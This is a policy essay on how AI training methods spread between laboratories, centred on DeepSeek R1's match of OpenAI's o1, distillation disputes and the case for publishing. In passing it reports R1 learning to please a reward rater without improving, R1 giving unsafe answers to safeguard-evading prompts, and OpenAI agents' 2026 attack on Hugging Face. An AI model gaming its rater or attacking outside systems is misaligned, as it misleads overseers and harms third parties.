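DeepMind and Google already had the chips, money and engineers, but Cottier thought they lacked a full appreciation of how useful a much larger model would be. DeepMind was already interested and passed GPT-3 in seven months, while Google took about 18. A former Google engineer told him that Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent even before OpenAI did, but that it might not have been a priority. Cottier concludes that attention to information matters as much as its publication.

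OpenAI seems to have tried to limit that attention. Cottier estimates that it delayed the paper by four months, and its staff wrote the paper to avoid hype. Interest still rose sharply after people with access to GPT-3 began posting examples on Twitter of what it could do. In the search data he used, GPT-3 made up a larger share of searches in China than anywhere else. If the data came from Google, which China blocks, the Chinese figure mostly reflects an unusual group of users and is weak evidence of what Chinese officials noticed.

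Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work by six months. He couldn't tell how much of this came from the paper and how much from inside knowledge or the publicity. The demonstrations on Twitter depended on the online service, so they would have attracted attention even if OpenAI had kept its training settings secret.

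## How DeepSeek matched a reasoning method that OpenAI had withheld

By 2024 OpenAI no longer published the kind of detail it had given in the GPT-3 paper. On 12 September 2024 it announced o1, a model that worked through a problem at length before answering. It published test results and a general description of the model, but not the training method. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which did about as well as o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. DeepSeek published its method, so the case shows both how long secrecy held back a rival and how quickly others could use the method once it was public.

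### What OpenAI revealed

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model. The company attributed the gain to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The training improved the model's "chain of thought", the intermediate steps it writes before it answers. Scores kept rising with more training and with more time spent on each problem.

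A competitor could therefore learn that the approach worked and roughly what it was. The announcement left out what tasks OpenAI trained o1 on and what it rewarded. OpenAI might have rewarded only correct final answers, graded every step, or had the model search through many branching solutions.

OpenAI also hid o1's raw chains of thought from users and showed them a summary instead. It wanted to monitor reasoning that nobody had trained to look good, but it also cited "competitive advantage." A competitor could have trained a model on the full reasoning.

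### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). That September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), with a long supplement. The first version left out most of the settings given below.

DeepSeek started from its own language model, V3-Base, which had 671 billion parameters and had already read 14.8 trillion tokens of text. It first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. Each training step went like this:

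1. The model received 32 questions with answers that a program could check, such as a mathematics problem with one correct number or a programming task with tests.
2. It wrote 16 answers to each question, including its reasoning.
3. The program gave an answer 1 point if the final result was correct and 0 if it was wrong. It also rewarded answers in the right format, but it did not grade the reasoning.
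4. The training system compared each answer's reward with those of the other answers to the same question.
5. It then adjusted the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

The comparison in the fourth step uses a simple formula:

A = (r − mean) ÷ standard deviation

Here r is one answer's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group of 16. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a correct answer scores +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. If 12 are correct, a correct answer scores only +0.58, so a correct answer counts for more when fewer of the others are correct. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, so the questions must be neither too easy nor too hard.

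DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older method, PPO, normally trains a second model of similar size to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory and computing power. GRPO also limits how far the model can change in one step and penalises the model for drifting too far from a recent copy of itself.

R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this. DeepSeek emphasizes a sudden rise in the model's use of the word "wait" after about step 8,000. But DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at around step 8,200, which may explain part of the rise.

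R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English in one answer. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four further stages:

- It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of worked solutions. These were correct answers from R1-Zero that people and another DeepSeek model had rewritten in a readable style.
- It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
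- It had the resulting model write many more solutions and kept the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned on the whole set.
- It finished with 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning, which also used other models' ratings of helpfulness and safety. It used those ratings only in the last 400 steps, because with more training the model learned to please the rater without getting better.

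Even this fairly full description has confused readers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey its authors have since updated, describes the third stage as further training of the second-stage model. According to the *Nature* version, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base for that stage. Anyone repeating the work would need to know which account is right.

DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero, the fine-tuning data and R1 cost $294,000 in total, assuming that its chips would rent for $2 an hour. That figure excludes failed experiments, salaries and V3-Base, which DeepSeek said had cost about $6 million to train.

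### How close R1 came to o1

| Test | What it measures | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | School competition mathematics | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| AIME 2025 | The next year's competition | 75% | 80% |
| Codeforces | Competitive programming (rating) | 2029 | 2061 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing existing programs | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science questions | 71.5% | 75.7% |
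| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China, so it took most of o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports, and the test conditions may have differed. o1 did slightly better than R1 on the 2025 AIME, which took place after R1's release, so neither model can have seen the questions in training. R1 had roughly caught up with o1 on problems that require careful reasoning, but it did worse on questions that test factual knowledge.

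R1 was also much easier to misuse than OpenAI's o1. When DeepSeek tested them with prompts designed to get round their safeguards, R1 gave unsafe answers 86% of the time and o1 did so 12% of the time. A filter that DeepSeek uses in its own service cut R1's figure to 4%, but people who download the weights have to add their own.

### Why it took only four months

OpenAI's announcement gave every laboratory a good reason to assign people and chips to reasoning models, and three Chinese companies soon had results. DeepSeek released a preview of R1 on 20 November 2024, ten weeks after the announcement, and Alibaba released its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, about a week later. Alibaba's model scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 44.6% for the early version of o1 that OpenAI had made public. Moonshot AI announced a model close to R1 on the day the full R1 came out. This pattern fits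 better with companies sharing a body of public research, and having all just seen that it could produce results, than with one company's luck or one leaked document.

DeepSeek knew that a method existed but still had to find it. It reports that it tried grading individual reasoning steps and using a search method related to the one in AlphaGo, without much success with either.

Much of the research was already public. OpenAI had published PPO in 2017 and its method for training models on human preferences in 2022. Also in 2022, Google researchers published work on getting models to write out their reasoning. OpenAI could keep o1's method secret in 2024, but it couldn't withdraw these earlier papers. The governments that agreed in 1961 to keep new centrifuge work secret had the same problem with research that was already published.

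DeepSeek had also done much of the work itself. It published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1, in a paper on mathematical reasoning. It also had a base model strong enough for the training to work. According to the *Nature* version, the same training repeatedly failed on DeepSeek's models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters and began to work well at 32 billion, so a company that knew the method but had only a weak base model would have gained little from it.

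DeepSeek may have matched OpenAI's method by training on OpenAI's outputs, but this is disputed. Microsoft and OpenAI investigated the possibility in early 2025, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report syndicated in Hindustan Times. OpenAI has since accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work, but has not published evidence that would let outsiders check how R1 was made.

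DeepSeek admits that some web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have learned from them. It says it did not add such answers on purpose. It also gives the model's knowledge cut-off as July 2024. If that is right, V3-Base's training data can't include anything written by o1, which came out that September. DeepSeek says that the later reasoning examples came from its own models.

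DeepSeek also tried its method on an Alibaba mathematics model from August 2024, too early to have learned from o1. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. (The experiment probably took place after o1's release, since the results include the 2025 exam, although DeepSeek's wording could mean it took place before.) So the method can work without o1's outputs, although the experiment can't prove what data R1 was trained on.

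| Explanation | What is documented | What remains unknown or only claimed |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | OpenAI's results and general description; several similar models within months | What DeepSeek was already planning in September 2024 |
| Earlier open research | The published papers that DeepSeek built on | How much time each saved |
| DeepSeek's own work | GRPO in February 2024; V3-Base | How far its reasoning work had got before o1 |
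| OpenAI's outputs | Some in the web pages that V3-Base learned from | Deliberate use to train R1 |

OpenAI's older outputs probably helped V3-Base a little, as they must have helped many models trained on recent web data. The case that DeepSeek copied o1's reasoning is much weaker, because OpenAI didn't show that reasoning to customers. However, most of the evidence in DeepSeek's favour comes from the company itself, and the reviewers at *Nature* could question its account but couldn't inspect its servers.

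If OpenAI had published o1's method when it announced the model, DeepSeek could have saved at most 130 days. It would have saved less than that, because it still had to finish V3-Base, train R1 and test it. By contrast, Meta took about 23 months to produce its version of GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published GPT-3's settings. The base model was the expensive part of both projects, and DeepSeek had nearly finished its own by late 2024.

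### Who paid for it

R1 was a foreign private project. When DeepSeek trained it, High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund with the same founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the company. No state funding for R1 has come to light.

American accusations about the Chinese state mostly concern the copying of models rather than of research methods. In September 2026 the US government alleged that Chinese companies had copied American models with Beijing's knowledge, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026). Anthropic had gone further in June and accused the Chinese government of complicity.

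State investment is better documented for some other developers. In March 2025, state-owned companies in Hangzhou and Zhuhai invested in Zhipu (also called Z.AI). Zhipu is therefore partly state-backed, but the investments don't show how much public money went into any one model. The Chinese government has also held its companies back. When the US government approved sales of a powerful Nvidia chip to China in January 2026, the Chinese government told AI companies not to rush to buy it, because it wanted to protect the country's own chip industry, according to 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit concerned about AI risks.

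### What others did with the published method

The first reproductions appeared within days. On 24 January 2025, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, announced that he and his colleagues had trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target, and that it had developed self-checking like R1-Zero's. Pan said the computing had cost less than $30. The experiment demonstrated the idea on one easy task, and the model had nowhere near R1's general ability.

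A serious reproduction took eight weeks. In March, researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University published *DAPO*, named after their variant of GRPO. They started from Qwen2.5-32B, an open Alibaba model that DeepSeek had also used to test its method. DeepSeek's version had scored 47% on the 2024 AIME. The DAPO team scored only 30% when it first applied GRPO, and complained that the R1 paper had left out key details. After several changes, including skipping questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, the team reached 50% in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It published its code and data.

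So the January paper was enough to point a strong team in the right direction, but the team had to work out the rest. DeepSeek published its full settings six months after the team had worked out its own. The project was partly state-backed in a loose sense, because one partner, Tsinghua, is a public university. The other partner, ByteDance, competes with DeepSeek in China.

In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, called R1 "quite influential" and thought it might have inspired almost all the reinforcement learning research on language models so far that year. The leading American companies rarely describe their training, so it is harder to tell what they gained. Those that already had reasoning models may have learned mainly that a simple version worked.

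DeepSeek had released R1's weights as well as the paper, and for many people the weights were more useful. In the *Nature* version of the paper, Qwen2.5-32B reached 47% after reinforcement learning with the published method. Fine-tuning the same model on about 800,000 examples generated with DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 72.6% and needed far less computing power.

### Training on a rival's answers

That 25-point difference explains much of the quarrel over distillation. A developer can train on a stronger model's answers without knowing how that model was made, so keeping the training method secret doesn't protect against distillation. Hiding the chain of thought offers some protection. R1's examples included its full reasoning, and a competitor who sees only a model's answers and summaries of its reasoning should gain less.

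In February 2026, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was using distillation to develop its next model. The same month, Anthropic accused Chinese firms of distillation attacks involving 16 million exchanges. It attributed most of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reported the claim and noted that Anthropic has consistently supported export restrictions on China.

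*Anthropic accuses China's Alibaba of stealing Claude's AI capabilities* (Kundu, 2026) describes a larger case. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic said that accounts operated by Alibaba's AI team had held more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. At that rate, a developer could collect as many examples as DeepSeek used for its distilled models in less than two days. But the number of conversations is a poor guide to how much Alibaba benefited, because some may have been testing or ordinary programming work, and many could have been worthless as training data.

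In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop its new model, Kimi K3. Moonshot replied that K3's performance came from original changes to its architecture, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. In that reply, Moonshot denied that distillation explains K3's performance, but did not deny using any distillation. The Treasury secretary threatened sanctions.

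On 8 September three American security agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies' support gives the accusation more weight than it would have if it came only from a company complaining about its competitors.

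China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless and threatened countermeasures, but much of its reply defended distillation. The ministry said that distillation is a neutral technique American companies also use, and that some of those companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The comparison is partly fair, but Chinese developers generally release their weights for others to use, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to build competing models from their outputs. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, quoted a Chinese technology expert who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

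In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. They shared only a limited amount because they were unsure what competition law allowed. According to Hindustan Times, the three had not yet shown how much of China's progress depended on distillation.

### The Google engineer

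American prosecutors have proved one major theft of AI secrets in court. Between 2022 and 2023, Linwei Ding copied more than a thousand confidential Google files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

The espionage charges required prosecutors to show that Ding intended to benefit a foreign government or knew he would. According to the Justice Department, he had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai and written that he would help China build computing infrastructure of an international standard. He had also started an AI company in China. The case therefore has a publicly documented link to a state, which the distillation disputes mostly lack.

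The information Ding took has no known link to R1 or to reasoning models. It covered building and running large computing systems, which Chinese developers are short of, but no public evidence shows that anyone used it to build such a system.

### How far behind, and why

Estimates of the gap depend on which models researchers compare. In January 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Epoch had earlier estimated that open-weight models from any country trailed the best models by about three months on average. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimated a lag of four to eight months for open models. 80,000 Hours gives a more recent figure of six and a half months for Chinese models, based on dozens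 of tests.

All of these measures are based on test scores. Developers can train for well-known tests, so a model may be further behind in everyday use than its scores suggest. Companies also use their best models internally before releasing them.

Computing power probably explains more of the gap than secret methods do. The United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and makes about 50 times as much, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies go to great trouble to get more, which suggests that better ideas are not all they lack. In 2025 four engineers carried suitcases full of hard drives from Beijing to Malaysia to train a model on rented Nvidia chips. Chinese companies have also bought over a million graphics cards designed mostly for gaming and design work.

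DeepSeek agrees. Liang said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In December 2025, DeepSeek said a later model, V3.2, had narrower knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less computing power.

Researchers cited by 80,000 Hours estimate that a country with China's computing power should be about 13 months behind, twice the measured gap. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap, equivalent to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. These figures support one another less than they seem to. If every doubling of computing power counts equally, quadrupling it would close half of a 16-fold gap, so the institute's two figures may be one estimate in different units. Efficient engineering, published research and open weights could also explain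 some of the difference between the expected and measured gaps.

The shortage of chips may also make it harder to repeat what DeepSeek did with R1. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 chips in a little over eight days, and all of R1's reasoning training cost about 5% as much as training its base model. For V3.2, DeepSeek reported that the equivalent figure was more than 10%. As developers spend more on this stage, companies that can read the method will more often be unable to afford to run it at the same scale.

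## Whether AI laboratories should publish their training methods

OpenAI did not publish o1's training method, but DeepSeek published R1's. By early 2025, researchers could therefore learn more about training a reasoning model from a Chinese company than from the American company that had announced the idea. American and Chinese companies both used to publish openly. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom described researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presenting their latest work at conferences and posting it online, sometimes with the code. The leading American laboratories have since stopped describing how they train their best models.

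### From staged release to no description

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but held back the weights of the larger versions because it worried that people would use them to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news. It released those versions in stages, ending with the largest that November. OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) traces the term to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker before they tell the public.

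OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 weights during the staged release, but it had described the method in a paper. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same.

OpenAI withheld the method too when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report gave no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data or training method, and cited competition and safety as the reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time but that safety would matter more later.

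Sutskever had expected since OpenAI's first weeks that it would become less open. In a January 2016 email (quoted in Willison, 2024), he worried that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He wrote that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" as OpenAI got closer to building AI, but that until then sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI was then a non-profit with nothing to sell, so the email is some evidence that its security worries came before its commercial ones.

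In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Papers that the company considered strategic now had to wait six months before publication. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* recounts that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

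Chinese developers have been more open. DeepSeek published most of R1's settings, and Moonshot's 2025 report on its Kimi K2 model described a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training). Neither company released its training data. This openness may not last. Alibaba unveiled its latest Qwen model without the weights, and the draft Chinese export rules would require a licence for some of these disclosures.

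Laboratories have also tried to limit what outsiders publish about them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that external evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over those publications, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators working inside one laboratory would take its secrets to another. Some existing contracts let a laboratory stop evaluators from publishing confidential information.

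Anthropic told Reuters that it lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major cuts. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI removed non-public data from its report on its agents' July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face and changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, although the researchers said their main conclusions had survived. More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for fully independent reviews.

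### Commercial secrets and security secrets

A company protecting its sales wants to hide a method from all competitors, including domestic ones, for as long as the method gives it an advantage. It also has a reason to hide results that make its products look bad. A company protecting national security would mainly want to keep the method from foreign states and dangerous groups. It might share the method with a domestic rival, and it would have no reason to hide poor test results.

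By this standard, most of what DeepMind's researchers described was commercial. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, they said the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. The research on OpenAI's models is harder to classify, because describing a flaw before its owner has fixed it can help attackers.

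When a laboratory keeps a method secret for commercial reasons, it keeps it from Beijing as well as from a competitor in California. The motive matters more for predicting what the laboratory will withhold and for how long. A company may publish a militarily useful method because the paper will attract customers, or keep a harmless one secret for years. Governments therefore can't rely on commercial interests to produce the secrecy that national security requires.

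DeepMind's six-month delay probably has a modest effect on a rival. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, six months of progress reduces it by a factor of 2^(6/8), or about 1.7. A rival cut off from the whole field's new methods for six months would therefore need about 70% more compute to keep up. DeepMind's delay should have a smaller effect, because DeepMind produces only some of those methods and its rivals make progress of their own.

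### Arguments for restraint

Better methods are responsible for much of the progress in AI. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that methods have made each unit of compute about three times as effective every year, while developers have used about five times as much compute. Together these increase effective compute about fifteenfold a year, and methods account for about two fifths of that growth on a logarithmic scale. A state that can't buy enough chips can still learn published methods for free.

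A method also keeps its value from one model to the next. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer. Anyone who had obtained this technique before it was published could have made all their later language models much more useful.

Many important methods can be described so briefly that they may leak even if a laboratory never publishes them. Experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted said the idea behind the transformer could leak through an overheard phone call. But a leak usually reaches one listener, who has to decide whether to believe it, while a paper gives everyone experimental evidence that the method works and how well.

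Publication also can't be undone, as governments discovered when they tried to make centrifuge research secret in 1960. When nobody knows how dangerous a method is, this is a good reason to wait, since the laboratory can still publish later. But the same reasoning applies to every paper, so a laboratory still needs some estimate of the harm.

Finally, a published method helps every reader who has the compute to use it. Few readers have enough compute to train a leading model, which also requires data and experienced engineers. But someone who lacks these resources can pass the method on to a richer group or use it to fill a particular gap in their own work. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable wrongdoers, who might have found the method anyway, and overlooking the larger number who would not have found it.

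### Arguments for openness

Bostrom argues that outsiders may help more with safety than with performance, because wishful thinking about safety can last longer. A developer who misjudges how capable a model is will soon find out from tests, but one who misjudges how safe it is may not find out until something goes badly wrong.

Outsiders can test a model without knowing how its developer trained it, so scrutiny doesn't always require publishing the method. But an evaluator who sees only the finished model has to take the developer's word that it didn't train the model's reasoning to look acceptable. Giving a few evaluators the training details would solve this problem without revealing them to foreign laboratories, as long as the evaluators can publish their conclusions.

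Publishing also helps laboratories recruit. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and Bostrom expects this to matter most to the most talented young ones, who have the most to gain from showing what they can do. A laboratory that stops publishing while its competitors continue may lose them. If all the leading laboratories stop together, none is at a disadvantage to the others, although some researchers may prefer a university.

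A laboratory that publishes its methods can also benefit from other people's improvements to them. DeepSeek, for example, could use the changes that ByteDance and Tsinghua University made to its R1 method, because they also published their work. Google, by contrast, published the transformer but was slow to make money from it, while OpenAI turned it into a very successful product and later stopped publishing its own methods.

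The argument from rediscovery is that withholding a method achieves little if others will soon find it. This was roughly true of o1's method. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that many groups can rebuild a model from a paper, but far fewer could have had the original idea. They also think researchers should not publish just because someone else is about to, since everyone could use that excuse, and should instead ask what rule the whole field ought to follow.

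This is sensible advice for a field that can agree on a rule. But it doesn't help predict how much time a paper would save a foreign programme, because that depends on what others will actually publish. Even if every American laboratory followed the rule, a Chinese laboratory could publish the method a month later.

### Why Bostrom's answer depends on the time scale

Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is good in the short term. Many people can use the same algorithm at once, so sharing it spreads the benefits at little cost. Over a somewhat longer period, requiring every company to publish might weaken their incentive to invest in research. A single laboratory that chooses to be more open, however, probably speeds up progress.

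His long-term worry is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Developers would have to make such a system do what they intend, and society would have to make sure that whoever controls it uses it for the common good. If every developer has the same methods, they differ mainly in compute and data, so more of them will be close to the leader. The leader then can't pause to fix a safety problem without being overtaken.

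Bostrom imagines a laboratory that needs six months to make a finished AI safe. Chinese models trail American ones by a measured average of seven months, so an American leader could pause for that long and still be slightly ahead. If published methods cut the gap to five months, the leader would be overtaken before it finished the safety work. Saving a competitor even two months could therefore matter. A smaller lead would also make it harder to stay ahead if making an AI safe made it slower.

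Bostrom also sees a political benefit in openness, because it reduces the chance that one small group will control advanced AI. But agreeing on limits becomes harder as more groups have the technology. He judges that the overall political effect is probably bad for humanity's long-term survival, though he calls his conclusions tentative and has no data to measure these effects. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might disagree, because nearly 1% of them die each year and faster progress might save some.

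His argument complicates the case for using secrecy to preserve an American lead. When everyone knows the same methods, compute matters more, and the United States has far more of it than China. Full openness would therefore narrow China's gap with the United States but not close it. American companies would also gain from Chinese methods, especially those that Chinese engineers developed to cope with a chip shortage.

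Bostrom suggests that a laboratory could publish freely while advanced AI is far off and stop later, since its early ideas would spread before the critical period anyway. OpenAI has roughly done this. But early openness then gives rivals no assurance that the laboratory will share the benefits of advanced AI, and if they expect it to stop publishing freely, they have more reason to race.

### Does the comparison with software flaws fit a rival state?

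Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research helps people who want to misuse it more than people who want to prevent misuse. For the attackers, they consider two main factors:

- whether the attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it or sharing it among themselves;
- whether they can understand and use it, which depends on their skill and on how much else they need.

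Whether defenders benefit from the knowledge depends on the same factors, as well as on how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it.

Publication makes the most difference to attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in this zone depends on what is published. A new idea helps strong teams that were close to finding it themselves, code helps weaker teams, and model weights help those who can't pay for training.

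Publishing software flaws often improves security because attackers can often find a flaw by themselves, while the maker can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to everyone over the internet. Many uses of AI exploit something much harder to fix. In one fraud, criminals used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. Recognising people by voice is useful, and no software update can replace it. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore tentatively argue that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases.

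The software comparison fits even less well when a state reads a paper to match a rival's AI, because the state isn't exploiting a flaw that the rival could fix. Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis covers intentional misuse and leaves out wider risks such as military instability. Its account of attackers is still useful here, because a state gains from a paper only if it can use the method and would not have had it soon anyway. A country with many chips but few experienced researchers may meet both conditions. China's best laboratories often have less to gain, because they would have the method fairly soon without the paper.

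The benefit to defenders is a weaker reason to publish training methods. Shevlane and Dafoe discuss whether scientists should have published uranium enrichment research in the 1960s, which is a closer comparison than software. Publication would have helped India and Pakistan build nuclear weapons but not defend against them. AI differs from centrifuges because the same model can find software flaws for an attacker or for the engineers who repair them. But the laboratory that invented the method already has it, so publishing mostly strengthens other defenders, such as allied governments and companies. Whether that benefit justifies helping a rival depends on how many of these other defenders can afford to use the method.

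Equality between rivals may also be less dangerous than this comparison suggests. Shevlane and Dafoe note that the spread of nuclear weapons can deter attacks, because attackers must fear retaliation. Nobody knows whether two states with equally good AI would deter each other in the same way.

### What keeping a method secret requires

Even if a laboratory doesn't publish a method, a foreign intelligence service may try to steal it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of protection, each including the measures of the levels below it.

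| Level | Whom it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic monitoring for intruders |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Encrypted devices; sensitive research shared only with the teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Formal compartments with lists of authorised people; no personal devices for research; monitoring of unusual staff behaviour |
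| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state services | Compartments separated by encryption; networks cut off from the internet; limits on travel and remote work; review of staff publications |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-style vetting; no remote work; nobody in more than one of the most sensitive compartments; possibly living quarters on site |

Central to this scheme is compartmentalisation, or dividing knowledge so that each person has only the part they need. Weights are files that a laboratory can keep on a few guarded servers, but methods are also in code, messages and people's heads. Suppose a new model depends on an unusual way of cleaning data, a change to its architecture and a new form of reinforcement learning. If three separate teams each know one of these, a spy in one team can't steal all three. But an engineer investigating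 why a training run failed might need to know them all.

Levels 1 and 2 are ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already have reached them. Level 3 would be noticeable but manageable. Levels 4 and 5 would change how a laboratory works, take years to prepare and probably need government help. Level 4, for example, rules out AI coding assistants that run on outside systems, so a laboratory would have to host its own inside the protected network.

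The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted mostly agreed that the top levels would be costly and that strong protection was necessary against states, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost. Most of the 20 participants were security specialists, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The group is therefore a better guide to how a laboratory could protect a secret than to how much research it would lose by doing so.

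That loss could cancel the benefit. If strict secrecy slowed a laboratory's research by a quarter, the laboratory would need 16 months to do a year's work. Secrecy would then have to delay the rival by more than four months a year to increase the laboratory's lead. The quarter is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real slowdown.

A laboratory that stops publishing but stays at level 2 or 3 mainly keeps its methods from companies, universities and states with weaker intelligence services. The states best able to steal a method often also have the compute to use it. Withholding can still slow them down, because even the best intelligence services can run only a limited number of operations. Stolen documents are also harder to use than published ones. The Soviet bomb project showed how hard it is to teach a large workforce from documents that the government can't admit to having.

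### Options between full release and secrecy

A laboratory can release a method, a model, both or neither, and can choose who gets them and when. The options affect different readers differently:

| Option | Rival with plenty of compute | Rival short of compute | Outside researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Can run this model and train the next | Can run and adapt this model | Can check nearly everything |
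| Full release after a delay | The same, but later | The same, but later | Can check only after the model is in use |
| Safety findings only | Learns little, unless the finding also improves training | Learns little | Can use the finding but may be unable to check it |
| Sharing with vetted parties | Gets nothing unless somebody leaks it | The same | Approved researchers can check; others rely on their reports |
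| Weights without the method | Can run this model and infer some of its design | Can run and adapt this model | Can study the model but not how its maker trained it |
| Method without weights | Can train a similar model | Gains most if the method greatly reduces compute | Can repeat the work only if they can afford it |

Delaying publication makes most sense when something useful happens during the delay. In computer security, the software's maker uses the time to write a fix. A training method has no equivalent fix, but the laboratory can use the time to extend its lead or examine the risks. The right length also depends on the method, because some give an advantage for weeks and others for years. If news of a method usually leaks within two or three months, the rest of a six-month delay mainly affects readers who have no contacts at the laboratory.

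Bostrom considers openness about safety techniques clearly good as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a laboratory's goals and governance. But safety techniques are hard to tell apart from other methods. Learning from human feedback began partly as safety research, so a rule that allowed laboratories to publish safety findings would probably have allowed them to publish it. It also became one of the most commercially valuable training methods of the following years. A safer rule would require laboratories to consider a finding's other uses before publishing it, even if they call it safety research.

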